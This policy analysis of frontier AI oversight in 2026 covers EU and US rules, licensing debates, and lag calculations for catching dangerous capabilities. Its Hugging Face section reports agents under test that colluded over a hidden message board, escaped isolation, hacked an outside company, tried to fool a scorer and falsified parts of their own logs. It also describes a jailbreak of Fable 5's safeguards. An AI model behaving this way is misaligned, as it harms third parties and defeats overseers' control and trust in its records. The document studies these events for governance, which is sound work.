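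### Europe's first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties by demanding information, inspecting models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

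In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disputed how far the Act reached, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) had reported similar doubts a month earlier, after a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test.

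By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In an open letter, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use the whole range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

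Nearly four months after the powers took effect, the AI Office's only known steps are still requests for information. Caution is understandable in a new regulator's first cases, since an investigation that a court later annulled would help nobody. The office may also be short of staff. When the Code came out in 2025, the independent experts who had led the work on its safety chapter called for 100 staff in the office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. Their statement, reproduced with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also warned that nobody at the office had the job of following the frontier of AI development. Without enough staff or anyone in that role, the office would probably learn of a new capability from the news.

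### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check them. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

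Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident. Three require harm: injury or death after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A discovery that a model can help someone make a pathogen fits none of these. Even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold, according to California officials cited by GovAI. The state can seek fines for violations, but the law gives it no power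 to withdraw a model.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. This is much shorter than the usual deadline under California's SB 53, but changes agreed with the governor brought the act closer to the California law, and faster incident reporting doesn't help with a discovery that isn't an incident.

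The federal position is less settled. Executive Order 14409 disclaims mandatory licensing, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. As of mid-October, the government had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Researchers who discover a dangerous capability under such a system can't tell whether their finding would change a decision, because they don't know what the decision was based on.

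Federal officials have also begun to demand incident reports. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force then declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. Nobody processed the applications, so the case shows that officials can choose to treat a harmless event as reportable. But according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November.

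Congress has several bills before it. RadarFirst, a compliance software company, describes the FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bill would require serious-incident reports within 72 hours, allow emergency orders, and override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act concerns emergency shutdown. A power to switch off a model could shorten the time between a decision and its enforcement, but officials would still need to learn of the danger and have a rule for when to act.

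| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Reporting deadline | Covers a capability that has harmed no one? | Can it end access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, with enforcement since August | 2 to 15 days for serious incidents | Yes, but with no fixed deadline for reporting it | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Only some cases of deception by a model | No |
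| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Rarely, if at all | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, with its framework unpublished in October | None made public | Unclear | Not through a licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 72 hours | Perhaps, through emergency orders | Perhaps, through emergency orders |

### The case for a licensing law

Supporters of licensing, including Smith, argue that liability and ordinary enforcement come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Another reason for licensing is that a company that restricts its own model after a worrying discovery may lose customers to a rival whose model has the same capability. A licensing authority can restrict both models.

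The EU's system is a good challenge to this argument. The Commission can already restrict or recall a model without a licensing scheme, so a licence may seem to add only paperwork.

A revocable licence mainly changes what happens if nobody acts. Under the AI Act, a model stays on sale until the Commission has gathered enough evidence to act, so delay favours the company. A licence can expire after six months unless the developer renews it with fresh tests, or lapse when a required retest is late. Delay then costs the company money, which gives it a reason to answer questions quickly. The company loses that incentive if the authority renews licences automatically, as an overworked one might.

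### The case for private verifiers

Another approach is to have private organisations do most of the checking. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". Governments would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Private regulators can pay more and hire faster than a government agency, and they could compete to develop better tests.

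A verifier may be lenient to the company that pays it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

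This is encouraging evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid matters more than whether they are private. The finding may apply only partly to AI. A second auditor who measures the same chimney a week later can expect a similar reading, but two competent teams can get very different results from the same model. Random assignment is also less useful for AI because few organisations can test frontier models.

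Verifiers are best suited to the retest in the sample condition. They can confirm a finding quickly, but a company that disagrees with its verifier can ignore the advice or look for another unless a public authority backs the result. Private verification therefore seems more convincing as part of licensing than as a replacement.

### The case against licensing

Critics say licensing is too slow for AI. The NRC's argument over filters took years, and the EU's early enforcement has not been quick either. Smith, who favours licensing, thinks speed may be a regulator's most important quality. A slow authority leaves dangerous models in use and keeps useful ones from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. Interim limits with fixed deadlines partly answer this objection, because the authority can restrict a feature before it finishes investigating. They work only if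 the authority has deadlines too, and the restriction lapses if it misses them.

Officials could also use licences for political ends. A government that can suspend a company's main product can punish it for its public statements or reward a friendlier competitor. But governments can do this without a licensing law. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to force Anthropic to suspend two models, and it approved the organisations in the GPT-5.6 preview by criteria that outsiders could not see. A law with published conditions, written reasons and a right of appeal would give companies more protection. Officials could still enforce the conditions selectively, though, and a company that depends on them for its next licence may hesitate to sue.

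Licensing could favour the largest companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million. Supporters reply that only a few companies build frontier models and that the rules can exempt everyone else. The experts behind the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training could cover hundreds of models within a few years. To keep smaller companies exempt, the authority would have to keep raising the threshold or replace it with one based on capability.

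Open-weight developers have a more serious complaint, which is that they cannot meet a condition to limit a feature within five days because they don't control the copies. An authority could judge an open-weight model only once, on what people might eventually get out of it with its safeguards removed. That would be a much stricter standard than a hosted model faces, and for the most capable models it might amount to a ban. The standard would be stricter because nobody can revise the decision later, but it would still push the market towards the few companies that can afford to run frontier models on their own servers.

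## The Fable 5 suspension and the Hugging Face break-in of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers did not need a licence to release a frontier model in the United States, but two events still tested the process that leads from discovering a problem to deciding what to do about it. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend a model three days after its release because researchers had found a way past its safeguards. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during an internal test. No change to the terms of a release could have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of it.

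### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave vetted partners Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic does not say when Amazon did this work or when the report of it reached officials.

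On Friday 12 June, the US government used export controls, the rules on which foreigners may receive sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

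On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after about 19 days offline.

### What each side said

On the day of the order, Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, that the flaws involved were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. On 30 June it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same flaws. It added that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code, which its first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic did not explain in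 the later account how much help the weaker models got, which can determine the result of such a comparison.

Anthropic also argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" at the frontier. Whether that is true depends on the standard, which the letter apparently did not state. If any narrow jailbreak is enough to justify a recall, Anthropic is right, because every safeguard in use can probably be bypassed in some narrow way. If officials meant only jailbreaks of models as good at hacking as Mythos, the standard would have affected very few models in June.

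The government said it was concerned that hostile actors could get past the safeguards and misuse the models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a more specific worry, from anonymous sources and still unconfirmed, that a group linked to China might reach Mythos this way. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

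The best public argument for the order came from outside the government. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, noted that Anthropic itself had considered the model too dangerous to release widely without safeguards. If people could easily remove those safeguards, the public would in effect have the dangerous version, and governments intervene over foreseeable risks of that size in other technologies. This argument seems right, but it depends heavily on how easily people could remove the safeguards. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method unlocked one borderline kind of task, which is far short of removing the safeguards altogether.

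Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the terms for lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised to give officials early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and to staff its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. None of the terms specifies what evidence would justify another suspension. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a commentary that doubts the wisdom of such interventions in general, argues that they should at least follow a predictable process so that companies know what standard they have to meet.

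### Did the finding concern a capability or a safeguard?

Public evidence suggests that the Fable 5 suspension concerned a safeguard. Anthropic already knew that the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking, so it had put classifiers on the public version. It set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's method got some requests within that margin past the classifiers, but did not produce anything that only a Mythos-level model could do. If so, the assessment of the model was still correct, and only the safeguard needed repair.

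This makes the suspension of Mythos 5 hard to explain. Its users were vetted organisations that already had access to the model's hacking abilities, so a way past Fable's filters gave them nothing new. The government may have had a separate concern about foreigners using Mythos, but Lutnick did not mention one in his published terms.

Anthropic repaired the safeguard by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Even so, if 1% of attempts got through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But a long run of blocked requests would probably attract attention, and Anthropic says the answers that do get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The 99% figure applies only to the method in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives no figure for variations on it.

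The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the increase, but *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days of Fable's return about tighter limits on coding and blocked questions about basic biology.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, the fix may have inconvenienced many programmers while keeping very little from attackers. The new classifier may also block related methods of reaching more dangerous abilities, which would be a better reason for it, but Anthropic's account includes no evidence of this.

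The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, the only source for this, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The Center for AI Safety reports that officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, so outsiders can't check what it tested. If CAISI did rate the original safeguards highly, that weakens the case for the order, although even strong safeguards may be inadequate for a very dangerous model.

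### Fast, but was it well-founded?

The feedback lag was only three days because officials restricted the models before anyone had publicly confirmed how serious the problem was. Acting this early can be reasonable if the possible harm is severe and the suspension is short. Officials also had some reason to expect worse, since Britain's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak before the launch.

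But the suspension lasted almost three weeks. Anthropic said on the first evening that it had checked the report and found the same level of capability in other models. Government testers could presumably have repeated that comparison over the weekend, then either published a reason to continue the suspension or let the model return while Anthropic improved the classifier.

The order was also badly matched to the danger, because export controls restrict users by nationality, while the danger of a jailbreak depends on what someone does with it. As written, the order would have let an American criminal use Fable while barring a Canadian engineer at Anthropic. A narrower order could have required all cybersecurity requests to go to the weaker model, as suspicious ones already did, and left the rest of the product available.

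On the public record, the decision was fast but not well-founded, though officials may have had secret evidence that would change this judgement. They also had a history of conflict with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. This does not prove that the June order was a punishment, but outsiders have little basis for ruling that out without published criteria.

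### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was using a difficult set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could hack. It had reduced their safeguards so that refusals would not hide what they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But without being told to, they found ways to communicate, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. One of the models, an internal research prototype similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of the break-in.

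OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The managers who later had to respond did not know about the message board or understand its importance. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. It repaired the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a message board again.

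The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, according to a Reuters reconstruction that Saunders summarises in *AIPolitics 25*. Hugging Face's own security team detected and contained it. The company announced the attack on 16 July and had also reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. OpenAI's investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

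Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI's models had carried it out, but the evidence that identified the models was in OpenAI's internal logs. If OpenAI had not investigated, or had not disclosed what it found, the AI behind the attack might have remained unidentified.

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that such monitoring offers much practical protection. Recognising bad behaviour in one transcript is easier than raising a useful alarm across millions, as the arithmetic of false alarms also suggests.

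### What METR found

METR published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from that group. METR concluded that the agents were looking for a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) had said the aim was to get the test solutions. The agents gained nothing either way, because the check they were trying to defeat did not exist in OpenAI's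 version of the test.

METR also found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A test that scores each agent separately will therefore understate what a large group can do, and this group formed without anyone designing it. The finding matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public and which OpenAI had rated below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Sol's agents reproduced one of the exploits used against Hugging Face, but the prototype led the main attack, so it is unclear whether Sol's rating was too low.

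METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, but investigators who rely on a model's logs may need a second record that the model cannot change.

METR's investigation was limited. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the very long transcripts, though METR says such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, which left out the earlier incidents during training, the investigated agents' later entry into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting choices, but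 it stands by its conclusions. The report is good evidence of what the investigated agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI should have stopped them in May.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. Investigators would need to run all the models involved, see complete records and interview staff, according to The Decoder.

### How officials learned of it and what they did

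*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a European Commission official who said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. If that is accurate, OpenAI must have told the Commission within about a day of connecting its models to the attack. But the EU's AI Office could not yet force OpenAI to do anything, because the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The unit that holds those powers has 36 people, according to The Next Web.

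Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters thinks this exemption probably covers the case, while Bastians and Herbosch argue that the incident was reportable. MLex (2026) explains that the exemption does not cover testing in the real world, but that nobody knows how it applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. GPT-5.6 Sol had gone on general sale on 9 July, so at least one of the models involved was on the market when the attack began, which seems to favour a duty to report.

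Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had made the incident public and claimed that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI said that the agents had carried out harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

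The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission sent further questions in November. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

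In the United States, state officials took the lead, and in August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but the prototype was only ever for internal use.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by early September. His office already had some leverage because OpenAI had accepted binding security commitments when he cleared its restructuring in 2025 (Shopifreaks, 2026, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*). A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California filed its own lawsuit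 on 16 November. OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

A court may eventually order OpenAI to change its practices, but no government is known to have restricted any of the company's models because of the break-in. By contrast, the US government had suspended Fable 5 over flaws that weaker models could reportedly find, even though there was no known victim. The difference is partly understandable because OpenAI had voluntarily locked away the prototype, kept the safeguards on the public version of Sol, and paused some of its training.

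### When the danger comes before release

A licence to release models would not have covered the prototype, so the licensing authority would have had no application to refuse and no public access to withdraw. Even a strict authority might not have known the model existed until the break-in was announced.

The internal tests were also more dangerous than ordinary public use in at least one respect. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Testers have good reasons to remove these protections, but tests of whether a model is safe to release then need strong containment of their own. Rules that apply only from release onward do not require that containment.

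OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments. The earliest case dated from April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The search is a strong argument for sharing incident reports between companies, because it uncovered break-ins that Anthropic had missed.

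Some proposals would regulate how companies develop and use models internally. Anderljung and colleagues considered a development licence meant to guard against theft, and the break-in adds the danger that a model may get out by itself. The FRONTIER Act would let the US government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The attack on Hugging Face might not have met that high threshold, and the message board in May surely would not have.

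Requiring companies to report what they have learned would alert regulators earlier. In late May, OpenAI staff saw that agents meant to be isolated were not. Under a rule like the one for nuclear plants, which covers dangerous conditions as well as accidents, that observation could have reached a regulator more than six weeks before the break-in. The regulator could then have asked whether the tests should continue.

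Developers run enormous numbers of tests, and small containment faults are probably common. If companies had to report every one, 36 officials could not keep up, and some companies might test less to avoid the paperwork. The reporting duty could instead cover only isolation failures in models with strong hacking abilities, especially when their safeguards are off.

OpenAI has adopted a stricter internal rule since the incident. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule is sensible and applies before release, but no outside authority enforces it.

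### The two cases, step by step

| Step | Fable 5 | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 June | Prototype: never released. GPT-5.6 Sol: 9 July |
| Find | Amazon researchers, by 12 June; exact date unknown | OpenAI team saw early signs in late May; Hugging Face detected the attack by 16 July, exact date unknown; OpenAI's alert came on 19 July |
| Report | Reached the US government by 12 June; exact date and route unknown | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI told the Commission, apparently by 21 July; exact dates unknown |
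| Confirm | Anthropic's first check on 12 June, with fuller results on 30 June; date of CAISI's tests unknown | OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July; METR published its findings on 26 August |
| Decide | Government order on 12 June, partly relaxed on 26 June and lifted on 30 June | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July; no known government decision to restrict a model |
| Enforce | Both models offline on 12 June; Fable 5 back on 1 July | OpenAI had locked away the prototype by 28 July, exact date unknown; no known government restriction to enforce |

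## Whether discoveries reach regulators in time

A response to a dangerous discovery has to take effect before most of the damage is done. The feedback lag, L, is the sum of five delays:

L = time to find + time to report + time to confirm + time to decide + time to enforce

A restriction achieves less if, by the time regulators impose it, the model has already contributed to serious harm or an open-weight model offers the same capability. If the developer has already replaced the model with a newer one, the restriction may apply to a model that few people still use.

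### Three simple calculations

Suppose a model is on sale for T months, people do the same amount of harm with it every month, and a restriction takes effect L months after release. A share L/T of the harm has already happened by then, so the restriction can prevent at most 1 − L/T of the total. If the model is on sale for 12 months and the restriction takes effect after three, it can prevent at most 75% of the harm.

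Use often grows after a launch. If monthly harm rises steadily from zero, a restriction halfway through the model's life can prevent 75% of the harm rather than 50%. The formula also leaves out substitutes. Suppose an open-weight model with the same capability appears after W months, and everyone who wants to do harm switches to it. The restriction then prevents only the harm between L and W, which is (W − L)/T of the total. With a lag of three months and an open-weight equivalent after five, the share of harm prevented falls from 75% to 17%.

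For a single catastrophe with a constant rate of r per month, the chance that it happens during a lag of L months before the restriction is 1 − e^(−rL). At a rate of 1% a month, the chance is 0.1% for a lag of three days and 5.8% for a lag of six months.

The rate is unlikely to be constant, because attackers need time to learn what a new model can do. If the rate rises steadily from zero, halving the lag cuts the risk to about a quarter. The formula also assumes that a restriction ends the danger, but an attacker who already has the answers may no longer need the model.

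| Feedback lag | Most harm a restriction can prevent over 12 months | The same, if an open-weight equivalent arrives after 5 months | Chance that a catastrophe comes first, at 1% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days, as with Fable 5 | 99% | 41% | 0.1% |
| 105 days, as in the sample licence | 71% | 13% | 3.4% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 10 years, the median for withdrawn drugs launched after 1960 | 0% | 0% | 70% |

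The last calculation gives the probability that defenders, meaning people who would report the capability, find it before attackers do. Suppose the two groups search independently and find the capability at constant rates, d for defenders and a for attackers. The first discovery is then d/a times as likely to come from a defender as from an attacker, so defenders find the capability first with probability d/(d + a). If defenders would need two months on average and attackers six, d is 1/2 per month, a is 1/6 per month, and the probability is 75%.

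Defenders have to find the capability before attackers do, and their report then has to lead to a restriction. If that takes another s months, the chance that attackers still haven't found the capability by then is d/(d + a) × e^(−as). A two-month delay reduces this chance from 75% to 54%, while a five-day delay reduces it only to 73%. The searches also aren't really independent, since attackers can read what defenders publish. Staged release lets vetted users start searching early. A two-month head start raises defenders' chance of finding the capability first from 75% to 91%, provided those users are looking for that kind of capability.

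### How soon an open-weight model catches up

Testers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

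GLM-5.3 followed in August. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, suggest a shorter gap. They found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. About five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could do this. The two estimates are compatible because a model can acquire the same kind of ability without matching Mythos Preview's overall strength.

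The gap in general ability between open and closed models is about as uncertain. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimated a four-month gap using an index that combines many tests, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a three-month estimate from October 2025. But *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, which may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

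A reasonable working estimate is therefore that open-weight models take four to seven months to match closed models at hacking. The 105-day lag in the sample licence is shorter than that, but it leaves only a few weeks to a few months in which the restriction does much good. If testers discover a capability in a closed model six months after its release, an open-weight model may already have it without anyone knowing. An authority that confirms such a discovery should have the leading open-weight models tested as well.

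Trained refusals remain after a model's weights are released, but users can often remove them with further training. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which develops Claude, competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM, but AISI also found little resistance in GLM-5.2 and in another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

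An assessment of an open-weight model can also go out of date quickly. On 8 July, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, finished assessing GLM-5.2 and judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Five weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and all its gains come from further training. It scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting flaws, and its hacking ability developed faster than Z.ai had expected. Others with the GLM-5.2 weights could in principle have trained them further too, though few have Z.ai's expertise.

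### How soon a successor arrives

Closed models also change quickly. Edwards and Emberson's list of release dates shows that OpenAI released five successors to GPT-5, including the programming model GPT-5.3 Codex, in the 259 days to 23 April 2026, an average of one every 52 days. Anthropic released four successors to Claude Opus 4 in 329 days, or one every 82 days. The pace has continued. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch's index, five months after the release of Fable 5.

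OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025. If someone had discovered a dangerous capability in it and the feedback lag had been 105 days, the restriction would have taken effect on 26 February 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and it released GPT-5.4 a week later.

An older model usually stays on the market after its successor is released. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, continued to answer the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. T is therefore usually longer than the time to the next release, and restricting the older model can still prevent harm. But the successor probably has the same capability, so a licence decision that covers only one version will leave much of the danger in place.

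### How long discoveries take

Public evidence on how long it takes to discover a capability is mostly scattered cases. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the weights were released, but it already knew which capabilities to look for. The attack on the weakened AES cipher took about a week to develop and nearly a month to check. Anthropic overlooked one break-in by its models for about three months.

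These cases cover different steps of the delay, so averaging them would be of little use. Because they also exclude capabilities that nobody has found yet, the typical delay is probably longer than in these cases.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In the model, each AI system has a true level of danger between 0 and 10. Testers estimate it by the highest level their tests detect, which is a lower bound. A sensitivity k describes how well the tests detect each further level. If the system is x levels above a danger threshold and k is constant over those levels, the chance that testers have missed the crossing is e^(−kx).

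In the simulations, danger rises by one level per time step. The table compares strong tests with weak tests that are a quarter as sensitive. The lags are averages over only the crossings that testers detect.

| Scenario | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive at all levels, threshold at 5 | Lag of 0.5 steps, almost no crossings missed | Lag of 1.5 steps, just under 10% missed |
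| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, threshold at 5 | Lag of just under 0.5 steps, about 10% missed | Lag of 1.27 steps, 40% missed |
| The same drop, but with the threshold above level 6 | Lag of around 1 step, over 80% missed | Lag of around 1 step, over 80% missed |

The 40% comes from the formula. With a sensitivity of 0.5 between levels 5 and 6 and 0.1 between levels 6 and 10, the exponent is 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9, and e^(−0.9) is about 41%.

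With weak tests, the average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when testing above level 6 gets worse, because the tests miss many of the crossings they would otherwise have detected late. A regulator that judged its monitoring only by how quickly past discoveries reached it could wrongly conclude that its monitoring was improving.

The steps measure AI progress, not months. If one step equaled the 52 to 82 days between two releases, a lag of 1.5 steps would be very roughly two and a half to four months, not counting the time needed to report and confirm a discovery. Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and assumed that tests never raise false alarms. They also explain that published results from METR and Apollo Research are not enough to estimate how sensitive real tests are.

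One recommendation is to divide a testing budget between dangers just beyond the current frontier and more severe ones. Testers who look only just ahead increasingly underestimate the danger, while those who test only for one distant threshold can't see how fast models are approaching it. Testers who start late must also build more tests in less time, with less information about the trend.

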